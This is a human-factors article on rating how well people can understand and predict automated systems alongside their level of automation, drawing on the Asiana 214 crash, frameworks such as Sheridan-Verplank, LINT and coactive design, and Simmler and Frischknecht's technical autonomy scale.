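# Rating how well people can understand and predict a machine, alongside its level of automation

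## What a level of automation does not tell you

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale that describes how much of a task a machine does and how much say a person keeps. Designers, regulators and researchers apply these scales to autopilots, diagnostic software, driving systems and other machines. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* (2015) traces the earliest scales to the end of the 1950s and compares the rival versions so that readers can pick one. Most of them are little help in judging interpretability, which is how well the people who work beside a machine can understand what it is doing and predict what it will do next.

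Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, use two self-driving cars to show what a level of automation leaves out. Both drive without human intervention, so both belong at the top of a scale of automation. One runs on fixed rules, always produces the same output from the same information, and learns nothing from its trips. The other learns, adapts its behaviour and exchanges data with other systems.

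A passenger in the fixed-rule car can reasonably expect it to handle a junction tomorrow as it did today, provided that its sensors pick up the same information. The learning car is less predictable because it may have changed since yesterday, and nobody can fully foresee which other systems it will draw on. But the fixed-rule car may also be hard to understand, since it may have thousands of rules and the passenger has probably read none of them. Simmler and Frischknecht therefore add a second axis to the scale, technical autonomy, which rates how independent, and so how opaque and unforeseeable, the machine is while it does its task.

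### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. The original table filled three pages. Most readers know the condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases that version, with a separate column for what the human learns.

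| Level | Who chooses and who acts | What the computer tells the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything | Nothing |
| 2 | The human chooses from the full set of options | All the options |
| 3 | The human chooses from a few options | The options it has kept |
| 4 | The human takes or leaves one suggestion | Its suggestion |
| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | Its suggestion, before it acts |
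| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes in a limited time | Its plan, before it acts |
| 7 | The computer acts on its own | What it did, always |
| 8 | The computer acts on its own | What it did, if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer acts on its own | What it did, if the computer so decides |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts on its own | Nothing; it ignores the human |

Up to level 6 the human gives up authority step by step. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the middle column stays the same. An operator who goes from level 7 to level 9 loses only information, because the operator already had no say over the action at level 7. So the scale, which people usually read as a measure of authority, also partly measures how much information the human gets. Levels 2 to 4 do differ in authority, even though the human always makes the final choice, because the computer takes over part of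 the choosing when it discards options. Simmler and Frischknecht's newer five-step automation axis also mixes authority with information, since its top two steps differ in whether the machine informs the human after it has acted.

At levels 7 to 9, any information the operator gets is also limited to what the computer has already done. The scale does not cover why the computer did it or what it will do next, so a level 7 machine could accurately report every action even if its operator had foreseen none of them.

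Parasuraman and his co-authors refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can have a different level at each stage. A diagnostic program might collect and weigh laboratory results by itself, then leave the diagnosis and prescription to a physician. (Researchers also use a combined measure, the degree of automation, which rises with the level and with how late in the task the machine takes over.) The stages show much more clearly where in the task the machine is at work, but they do not distinguish the two cars, since both sense the road, interpret it, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

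The inventors don't deserve all the blame for this. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Shneiderman (2020) repeats the remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* while arguing against one-dimensional scales in general.

### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers met the problem early because airliners acquired capable automation while pilots kept full authority over it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots who described incidents repeatedly asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", and also asked what the automation would do next.

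Woods and Sarter call such an episode an automation surprise, a term also used in Sarter, Woods and Billings's handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (1997). The crew is surprised by something the automatic flight system does or fails to do. The episode usually starts small, when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes its own behaviour based on earlier inputs, its internal logic and sensor readings. From then on, the crew's picture of the system differs from what the system will do. The crew generally discovers this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may have little room to recover.

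According to Woods and Sarter, the danger is greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. None of these three conditions is a level of automation, although the first becomes more likely as the level rises.

Many surprises involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves, so the same action by the operator has different results in different modes. Mode confusion is when the operator loses track of which mode is active or what it implies. A mode error is a resulting action that would have been right in another mode. Extra modes make a system more flexible, but as Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they also give the operator more to know about the system and more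 to keep track of while it runs.

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the airplane was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed to descend faster. The airplane was below the crew's target altitude, so the system began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, to switch to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change.

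The airplane then slowed with its engines at idle. At 500 feet it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the proper path. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that the airplane was too slow and too low, but they didn't begin to abort the landing until it was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

The crew had the authority to push the thrust levers forward at any time during the approach. The pilot had just overruled the automation, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode he misunderstood. UPI (2013) reported in *NTSB: Autopilot, autothrottle off at time of Asiana 214 crash* that he later told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD.

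His belief was wrong but understandable. According to Informa Markets, if the crew disconnects the 777's autothrottle completely and the airplane gets too slow, the autothrottle turns itself back on and adds thrust, but it does not do this if it is still connected and in HOLD. The captain had seen the autothrottle turn itself back on in simulator training and was impressed. The autothrottle also resets to its speed mode, which controls speed automatically, when the autopilot is off and both pilots' flight directors (the displays that show where to steer) are off at the same time. Asiana crews sometimes switched both flight directors off and on again as an informal practice, but according to the NTSB's slides *Operational Factors*, the two were never off at the same moment on this approach, and Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the reset.

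It is less clear how much the pilot could have known. Two colleagues who took a class with him that April said the instructor had specifically warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD. But FlightGlobal quotes the head of training at another large 777 operator, who doubted that the exception was widely known among crews.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was mainly the crew's mishandling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abort. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, the inadequate description of that complexity in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, fatigue, and weak supervision. Boeing disputed the point about complexity, arguing, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, that crews had used the system successfully for over 200 million flight hours and more than 55 million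 safe landings. That record is good evidence that the system rarely leads to a crash, but much weaker evidence that pilots can predict it, because, as Woods and Sarter found, skilled crews routinely work around automation they find awkward, and most breakdowns between crew and machine have no serious consequences.

Drivers face the same difficulty with far less training. The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier survey in which people could tell the two ends of this scale apart but had trouble with the levels in between, where a driver most needs to know who is responsible. In the paper's own study, 20 drivers in the San Francisco Bay area tried a prototype car with a Level 2 mode that assisted them and a Level 4 mode that took over completely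 in congested traffic. (In fact, a hidden person drove from the back seat.) When asked afterwards to explain the modes, the participants talked about the traffic, the car and, most of all, themselves. About half of their statements concerned the driver's role, such as what they had to operate, how much attention they had to pay and who was in control. The study covered too few people and modes to show how well drivers predict such systems, but it suggests that a level defined by technical function leaves out much of what drivers use to make sense of a car.

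### Traceability, transparency and predictability

Writers on this subject often use one word, usually "transparency" or "interpretability", for three things that one has to measure in different ways.

A machine has *traceability* if someone who inspects it can follow its path from input to output. *Transparency* is how much the display shows the operator about the machine's goals, reasons and expected results. *Predictability* is how accurately a person can say in advance what the machine will do, and it can be rated only for a specified person and range of situations. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Simmler and Frischknecht, for instance, call a system transparent if an observer can trace its steps, which is traceability in the sense used here.

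The 777's autothrottle was not equally traceable, transparent and predictable. It followed fixed logic, and investigators could reconstruct each mode change and its cause, so its traceability was high. It was less transparent, because the display showed the word HOLD but not that the engines would stay at idle while the speed fell, so the pilot had to remember that. Its predictability depended on the pilot. The instructor who had warned his class about HOLD from personal experience could have predicted what the autothrottle would do, but the pilot flying could not, even with the same machine and display.

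Interpretability includes both understanding a machine and predicting it, and people can do either without the other. An explanation of why a machine did something can come long after the event, but a pilot needs to know what the machine will do next in time to act. Simmler and Frischknecht describe a program that weighs many factors to reach a decision. It always gives the same result for the same input, but its operator cannot fully trace how the factors count in a single case. An operator who has handled enough similar cases may predict the program's decisions quite well and still be unable to explain any of them. Conversely, an engineer may understand every line of a program that was deliberately designed with a random element and still be unable to predict its next result.

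An operator's fluent explanation of a machine is poor evidence that the operator can predict what it will do. The pilot of flight 214 had an explanation of how the autothrottle worked, and it would probably have sounded reasonable to anyone who did not know about its HOLD mode.

### Trust and reliance

People want to understand and predict a machine largely so that they know when to depend on it. *Reliance* is behaviour that an observer can record, namely acting on a machine's advice or leaving a task to it. *Trust* is an attitude, so an observer usually has to ask about it. The two often go together, but a physician may follow a diagnostic program she distrusts because she has no time to do otherwise, and another may trust the program but ignore it out of habit.

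Reliance is *appropriate* when a person relies on the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Misuse* is accepting wrong advice, and *disuse* is rejecting correct advice. Misuse can also occur when the machine gives no advice. The crew of flight 214 left airspeed to a device that was not controlling it, and the NTSB named reliance on automation as one reason they monitored their speed so poorly.

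Disuse lowers the *hit rate*, which is the share of correct advice that a person accepts. Misuse lowers the *correct rejection rate*, which is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a physician who accepts every suggestion has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero, and one who rejects every suggestion has the reverse. If the program is usually right, the first physician will look excellent on a simple count of correct decisions, even though she catches none of the program's errors, including those where her judgement is the only safeguard.

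### The order of the work

Someone who has to rate a human-machine system, or check another person's rating, can take the job in six steps.

1. Choose a framework. If the scale has no place for interpretability, the two self-driving cars will come out the same however carefully one applies it.
2. Rate the machine. This is mainly a matter of traceability, and engineers and documents can settle most of it before any operator is involved.
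3. Choose the display, that is, decide how much of the machine's goals, reasons and expected results the operator should see. The rating helps here, because nobody can display reasons that nobody can trace.
4. Test prediction. Have the people who will do the job forecast what the machine will do, in the situations they will meet, including the unusual ones.
5. Test reliance, with advice that is sometimes wrong. It helps to have the results on prediction first. If operators accept bad advice, one can then check whether they had failed to see the error coming or had seen it and gone along anyway, which call for different remedies.
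6. Set human control: what the operator may decide, and how far the operator can change what the machine does while it is doing it (its directability). Legal requirements for human control also enter at this point. The step comes last because a veto is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to use it.

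## Choosing a framework that has a place for interpretability

Several researchers have added axes to the level of automation, but only some of these axes concern interpretability. One way to check a framework is to rate the two self-driving cars with it, the one that follows fixed rules and the one that learns. Different ratings are not enough, because an axis may be measuring how clever or complicated the cars are, which only tends to go with being hard to understand.

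### Intelligence and complexity as substitutes

In 1989, Victor Riley proposed an early scheme that rated machines on two axes, autonomy and intelligence. A clever program that may only give advice therefore gets a different position from a simple device that acts on its own. An engineer who knows the design can rate both autonomy and intelligence. The learning car would probably score higher on intelligence than the fixed-rule car, but intelligence is a poor guide to how well people can predict a machine. More intelligence can make a machine's steps harder to predict while making its results easier to predict. For example, a weak chess player can be very confident that a strong chess program will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does.

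In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that people use "autonomy" to mean three separate things, and they give each its own axis.

- The command relationship. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for human input, "on the loop" if the machine works by itself but the human can step in, and "out of the loop" if the human cannot step in.
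- The complexity of the machine. "Automatic" machines, such as toasters and tripwires, respond in a simple mechanical way. "Automated" machines follow more complex rules. "Autonomous" machines direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could directly predict by inspecting their code.
- The type of decision. A toaster and a land mine both use simple switches and both leave the human out of the loop, but a mistake by the mine is much worse.

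Scharre and Horowitz say that the three axes are independent, which is right in the sense that a position on one does not fix the position on another. Their example of an "autonomous" machine is a thermostat that learns, which is at the top of the complexity axis even though it only controls the heating. A land mine is at the bottom of that axis, yet no human controls it. In practice the axes may still be correlated, for example if designers keep a person in the loop because they can't foresee what a machine will do.

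The complexity axis separates the two cars, because the fixed-rule car is automated and the learning car is autonomous. But only someone who can read the code can apply the test for "autonomous", and that person is rarely the operator. The owner of a learning thermostat has never seen its code but may know after a month exactly when the heating will come on. The autothrottle of flight 214 would rate as automated because it followed fixed rules, yet it still surprised the pilot. So the axis partly covers traceability, and it covers predictability only for an engineer with the code. Scharre and Horowitz also concede that there are no clear boundaries between the steps and that people may disagree about where a system belongs, so a rater should write down the reason for each rating.

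Janssen and Kuk, in *The challenges and limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance* (2016), focus on a different audience, the public affected by government algorithms. They combine automation with complexity, assuming that complexity makes algorithms opaque. They warn that as algorithms become more autonomous and less visible, the public finds it harder to detect them and to check whether they are impartial.

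The assumption fails in both directions if opacity means that people cannot predict the machine. The software in a modern automatic transmission combines several sensor readings at once, and few drivers could follow how it works. But most drivers can predict that the car will change up as it gains speed and change down when they press hard on the accelerator.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives straight until it hits something, turns 100 degrees to the right and drives on. This rule fits in one sentence and involves no chance, but the owner can hardly say where the machine will be in ten minutes. If its heading is off by one degree, it will be about seven centimetres to the side after four metres, which is enough to miss a chair leg it would otherwise have hit. From then on it takes a completely different path. Someone who used complexity to measure opacity would flag the transmission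 as opaque but not the vacuum cleaner.

Complexity works better as a sign of poor traceability. An inspector with a recording of the vacuum cleaner's run could explain every turn, but would need far more time to do the same for the transmission. But a machine can also be hard to trace for other reasons, such as secrecy. If a public agency scored applicants with a secret three-term formula, they could not trace their scores even though the algorithm is simple. A complexity axis does not cover this case, although Janssen and Kuk's remark about visibility does.

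### Control, location and number

Two other extensions show how a framework can gain axes and still have no place for interpretability.

Shneiderman puts human control and automation on separate axes, whereas on older scales a machine can only gain automation if the human loses control. A designer can therefore aim for high levels of both, as in a digital camera that sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Bicycles and pianos have high human control and low automation, and clocks and mousetraps have little of either. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes have high automation and low human control because no one has time to intervene.

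The designer rates the machine by judgement, since Shneiderman gives no scoring procedure. The two cars get the same position because their passengers have the same amount of control. Even machines as different as an airbag and a high-frequency trading algorithm can share a position, because neither gives people any control once it is running. But the airbag is easier to predict, since nearly everyone knows what it does in a crash. Shneiderman mentions the financial "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars in a few minutes.

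Shneiderman reserves high automation with low human control largely for tasks that people understand well and can predict. But a machine can do a predictable task in an unpredictable way. His example of excessive automation, the Boeing 737 MAX, has the same problem. He places the aircraft at the far end of the automation axis. Its manual did not describe the flight-control software, called MCAS, and the pilots had no training in how to override it. His own account suggests that much of the fault was that the pilots did not know the software was there, and designers could have corrected this without moving the aircraft along either axis.

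*The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation* (Cabrall, Sheridan and colleagues, 2018) adds more axes. It describes who controls a vehicle by location, identity, number and time (LINT). Location runs from local to remote. Identity runs from human to computer, and corresponds roughly to the ordinary level of automation. Number is the number of vehicles divided by the number of agents in control, and time is how the other three change during operation.

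A short notation gives location, identity and number in that order, separated by dots. Manual driving is 1.1.1, which means the controller is local, is human and controls one vehicle. A self-driving pod is 1.5.1. If the pod meets road workers waving traffic through a red light, it might call for a remote human, and control would move from 1.5.1 to 3.1.1. Cabrall and colleagues write the whole arrangement as 1-3.1-5.1, using ranges for the values that change over time.

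Anyone who knows how the operation works can fill in these numbers, which are useful for planning things like how many remote operators a fleet needs. They don't measure whether the remote operator can tell what the car was about to do when it called for help. Both self-driving cars are rated 1.5.1. The only mention of predictability is a remark that fixed arrangements are easier to predict and understand than adaptive ones. This is plausible, but it concerns who is in control at a given moment, and a machine that is always in control can still surprise people.

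| Framework | What it adds | Who can rate it | What it captures of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley | Machine intelligence | Engineers who know the design | Nothing directly |
| Scharre and Horowitz | Command relationship, complexity, type of decision | Engineers with the code for complexity; users can rate the rest | Some traceability; predictability for someone who reads the code |
| Janssen and Kuk | Complexity | Engineers; the public seldom has access | Some traceability |
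| Shneiderman | Human control | Designers | Nothing directly |
| Cabrall and colleagues | Location, number of agents, change over time | Anyone who knows how the operation works | Nothing directly |

### The case against levels

Some critics think that adding axes is a mistake because the level itself is the problem. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, abandoned levels of autonomy in a 2012 report. According to Scharre and Horowitz, it did so because different writers' levels rarely match. Shneiderman quotes the Board as saying that levels are attractive but have been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. He also quotes Bradshaw and colleagues, who warned in 2013 that myths about autonomy lead designers to further misconceptions.

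Hoffman, Jonker and colleagues (2011) call levels of autonomy incomplete and insufficient for designing complex human-machine teams, mainly because levels neglect interdependence, or what people and machines need from each other while they work. Two colleagues who have divided a job perfectly still warn each other of hazards, report delays, and check each other's results.

Another practical difficulty is that operators seldom work with only one machine. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*, point out that an operator may have several automated systems, each with its own changing level, and that these systems do not always exchange information. No single level describes such a control room. Lundberg and Johansson also note that the classic scale ties more autonomy to less communication.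 A designer does not have to combine the two, and a rater who assumes that all machines must fit the scale will miss the option of a highly automated machine that keeps its operator well informed.

### Coactive design

The most developed alternative is coactive design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, propose as a way to design people's work with robots. Instead of giving the machine a level, the designer lists the activities in which human and machine depend on each other and works out what each activity requires in three respects:

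- Observability: each party can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough that the other can reasonably rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Observability is close to transparency but broader, because it includes whether the operator can interpret what the display shows. Coactive design has no separate category for traceability. An operator who can see what the robot is doing, predict its next step and change that step may not need to know how the software arrived at it, although an accident investigator would.

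The designer records the analysis in an interdependence table. Each row is a capacity that the task requires, such as recognising an object. The designer picks a possible performer and colours the performer's cell green if the performer can do it, yellow if the performer is not fully reliable, orange if the performer has some capacity but not enough, and red if the performer has none. In the cell for a supporting team member, red instead means that the supporter cannot help, orange means that the performer needs the help, yellow means that the help would make the result more reliable, and green means that it would make the work more efficient. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the exercise.

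Johnson and colleagues work through an example from a 2001 thesis by Fong, in which a robot has to find its way around obstacles. The robot can steer around an obstacle by itself, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could simply drive through. The row for that capacity looks like this:

| Capacity | Robot performs | Human supports | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
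| Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Yellow: able, but not fully reliable | Yellow: can make the judgement more reliable | The human can see the obstacle | The robot asks for help when it needs it, before it drives on | The human's answer changes what the robot does |

The two yellow cells show that the human's help is optional but useful. If the designer decides to support it, the human must be able to see the obstacle to judge it, the judgement must affect what the robot does, and the human must be able to count on the robot to ask. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer. When the robot was uncertain, the screen showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

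The row also shows a limit of the method. Fong's robot asked only when it was uncertain, so it would not ask about an obstacle that it had confidently misjudged. To catch those errors, the operator would need to predict which obstacles the robot would misjudge. A designer can see from the table that prediction matters at this point in the task, but would have to test a given operator to find out how well that person can do it.

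Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow network. For a task that involved picking up a hose, the team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. This raised the level of automation, but the grasp kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it.

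The team then made the script run one step at a time with a preview of the next action. The operator could see and predict each step but could do little with the prediction, because after any failure they still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts, and about half ran without intervention. Eight failed at their task, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

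The team placed first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is modest evidence for coactive design, because the teams differed in their software and operators, among other things, and nobody ran the same team without the method. The script is more informative, because the team changed one feature at a time on the same task and could see what each change added.

Designers can use the table whether they regard the robot as a teammate or a tool, because either way they have to work out what its user must see, foresee and be able to change. Shneiderman rejects the idea behind the method, that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", and argues that designers should treat them as tools for human purposes.

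### The 2018 debate on whether levels are useful

Levels of automation also have defenders. A 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* presented both sides. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the issue opens with a paper by David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the well-known scales.

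Kaber concedes that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results and that many use artificial tasks. But he wants to keep the levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. In his slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) calls for descriptions of how people respond to the various levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks. He gives the SAE driving levels as an example of a scale that researchers could specify further.

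Mica Endsley, who had developed that well-known scale with Kaber, also defended levels in the issue. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treat the level of autonomy as one of several design choices. The designer sets the level for each task, and it can shift as needs change. This avoids some of the criticism because it doesn't reduce a whole machine to one number.

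Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that the degree of automation can answer some of Kaber's concerns. The idea is that as the degree rises, people perform better while the automation works but worse when it fails and they have to take over. If this trade-off holds reliably, a designer can use the degree to estimate how much worse people will handle failures after an extra step of automation. The main support is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

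Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the trade-off holds in complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own study of licensed nuclear power plant operators. They gave each result as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent trend. For routine performance on the main task, the correlation was 0 in three studies, 1 in a study of airline pilots and about −0.8 in a study of military personnel, whereas the theory predicts a positive correlation in all five. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation rose, although the theory predicts that it would decline.

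These figures weaken the theory without refuting it. The method treats two conditions as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment that misses a real effect is scored as 0. Jamieson and Skraaning, who took the method from the meta-analysis, have their own doubts about it. Their safest conclusion is that the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks, and that control room designers should not rely on it.

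They also report that practitioners had tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines gave their pilots an official scale of automation levels, then found that the many on/off combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle have no natural order. The airlines went back to letting pilots choose the right combination for the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is only an anecdote, but the airlines' experience carries more weight because they used the levels in daily operation before giving them up.

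Kaber argues that there is nothing better than levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that predicts poorly. Part of the disagreement may come from a misunderstanding about what the levels are for. Sheridan writes in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank proposed them to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as design guidance.

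Both sides of the debate argue about whether a level of automation predicts how well people perform. They don't address whether people can predict the machine, so the debate settles less about interpretability than it seems to. A level is still a reasonable shorthand for who has authority over a particular function, but everything else, including interpretability, has to be described separately.

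### How to choose

The choice depends first on what the rating is for. A regulator or buyer comparing many machines needs an axis with ordered steps. Scharre and Horowitz's complexity axis is usable, but Simmler and Frischknecht's technical autonomy is a better candidate because it directly addresses opacity and unforeseeable behaviour. A designer building one system will learn more from an interdependence table. Someone planning a fleet of remotely supervised vehicles can use LINT if another method covers interpretability.

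An accident investigator needs a framework that includes the timing of events. Lundberg and Johansson mark the points at which the operator could perceive what was happening, decide what to do and act. The crew of flight 214 noticed the problem and acted on it too late, and a rating by level would not show this delay.

Whatever the purpose of the rating, the rater should name the function being rated. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term, because a car that drives itself still leaves the destination to a person. He suggests asking whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular mission and conditions. Predictability should be rated the same way, because a car that is easy to predict on a motorway may be baffling at roadworks.

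It also matters who will do the rating. Engineers with access to the code can rate complexity and traceability, but they are bad judges of what an operator can predict, because they know too much. Operators can say what they need to see and predict, so they are essential for an interdependence table. But they should not certify their own ability to predict the machine, as the pilot of flight 214 showed. An outsider without access to the code should record traceability as unknown rather than guess it from how complicated the machine looks.

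Finally, the ratings for automation and opacity should stay separate, because averaging them can give very different machines the same score. An automatic train with simple rules might get 5 for automation and 1 for opacity, while an inscrutable program that only gives advice might get 1 for automation and 5 for opacity. Both average 3, but they call for quite different precautions. A single rating for a whole machine has a similar weakness, since a good overall rating for the 777's automation could easily have hidden the one mode that the pilot misunderstood.

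A task-by-task analysis avoids this but takes a lot of work. A job with 20 required capacities and two possible performers needs 40 assessments of the performer and at least as many of the supporter, and the requirements still have to be written after that. A sensible compromise is to rate every function coarsely and keep the full table for functions where an operator's wrong prediction could do serious harm.

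## Rating how traceable the machine is

Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy has two five-level scales, one for automation and one for technical autonomy. They wrote it for managers, lawyers and officials as well as engineers, so in principle a rater needs no technical training. The rater determines the level of automation from how the human and the machine divide the work, then determines the level of technical autonomy by answering four yes-or-no questions about the machine.

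### The level of automation

Before using either scale, the rater has to say what the human and the machine do together. Simmler and Frischknecht mean a lasting function, such as diagnosing patients. A single act is too small a unit, because any act a machine performs looks fully automated in isolation. For example, a diagnostic program adds up a risk score without help, even if a physician makes every decision about the patient.

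| Level of automation | What the machine does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts forward options | Decides what to do |
| 2 | Picks one option and carries it out if the human agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 3 | Picks one option and carries it out unless the human objects | Can veto |
| 4 | Decides and acts, then reports what it did | Learns what happened |
| 5 | Decides and acts without reporting | Nothing |

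Four of these levels come from a scale that Endsley published in 1987, and level 4 comes from a 2006 paper by Weyer. The taxonomy has no level for purely manual work because it covers only work that people share with machines.

Simmler and Frischknecht put self-driving cars at level 5, the top of the scale, because nobody has to intervene. By their own definitions, though, a car that tells its passenger about each manoeuvre belongs at level 4. To choose between these levels, a rater also has to decide whether a log that nobody reads counts as a report. It is safer to say that it doesn't, because the operator knows no more than if there were no log.

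### Four questions about technical autonomy

Simmler and Frischknecht found nothing they could borrow for the second scale. They reviewed the literature on what makes a machine autonomous and settled on four features, each of which makes the machine harder to trace or predict. They left out complexity, which Janssen and Kuk use, because they regard it as a consequence of advanced technology.

| Feature | Question | Answer that raises autonomy |
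|---|---|---|
| Non-transparency | Can a user or observer follow how the machine gets from input to output? | No |
| Indetermination | Does the same input always lead to the same output? | No |
| Adaptability | Can the machine learn from its experience? | Yes |
| Openness | Can the machine widen its own input, for example by working with other systems or looking for new data? | Yes |

"Non-transparency" here means a lack of traceability. A rater can't simply count the yeses, since "yes" lowers the rating on two of the questions and raises it on the other two. The answers have to match one of these five rows:

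| Level of technical autonomy | Traceable path | Same input, same output | Learns | Widens its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Non-transparent | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Indetermined | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Adaptable | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Open | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A program is at level 2 if it weighs many factors in a fixed way that its operator cannot follow. Level 3 typically involves deliberate randomness or a link to an outside variable whose value the programmers could not know. Simmler and Frischknecht give a system based on a machine-learning algorithm as an example of level 4. If that system can also get new learning data from an internet database, it is at level 5.

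The question about the same input can be hard to answer because the rater has to decide what counts as input. A calculator's memory recall key gives different results depending on the number stored, yet nobody would say that the calculator behaves randomly. Simmler and Frischknecht cite a stricter definition, under which a system is determined if each of its possible states leads to exactly one next state. Under that definition, the contents of the memory are part of the input.

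The same goes for the modes of an autopilot. An engineer who counts the mode as input will call flight 214's autothrottle determined, even though it responds differently to the same loss of speed in different modes. That is correct on this scale and gives the autothrottle a low rating. But Simmler and Frischknecht also describe level 1 systems as fully predictable, which is true only for someone who knows both the rules and the machine's current state.

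### A calculator and two diagnostic programs

Simmler and Frischknecht give a simple calculator as an example of level 1 technical autonomy. They do not place it on the automation scale, where its level depends on its function. If a bookkeeper uses it to prepare invoices, the calculator supplies a figure and the bookkeeper decides what to do with it, so level 1 automation is the closest fit. Anyone who can do the sum by hand can follow the path from input to output. The same keys give the same result as long as the memory is the same. The calculator learns nothing and gets numbers only from its keys, so its technical autonomy is also level 1.

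Their medical example has two versions. The fixed version is a program with clearly defined variables and algorithms and no data beyond a restricted dataset. A physician enters the symptoms and the program lists possible diagnoses, so its level of automation is 1. It does not learn, and it gives the same list for the same symptoms. Its technical autonomy is 1, like the calculator's, if it follows a short checklist that the physician can work through, and 2 if it combines dozens of factors with weights that the physician cannot follow.

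The other version learns from earlier diagnoses and gets data from networks or other machines. The same symptoms may lead to a different list next month, and the physician cannot tell which past cases or outside data caused the change. Its technical autonomy is 5. If the hospital disconnected the program from other systems but let it keep learning from the hospital's own patients, the rating would fall to 4.

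A program's authority is rated separately from its traceability. Simmler and Frischknecht imagine a program that reaches a single diagnosis and orders medication without human influence. Its level of automation is 4 if it informs the physician afterwards and 5 if it does not.

| System | Level of automation | Traceable path | Same input, same output | Learns | Widens its input | Technical autonomy |
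|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator used for invoices | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Fixed program that weighs many factors and lists diagnoses | 1 | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Learning, connected program that lists diagnoses | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Learning, connected program that orders medication and reports it | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Like the two self-driving cars, the two programs that list diagnoses differ only in technical autonomy.

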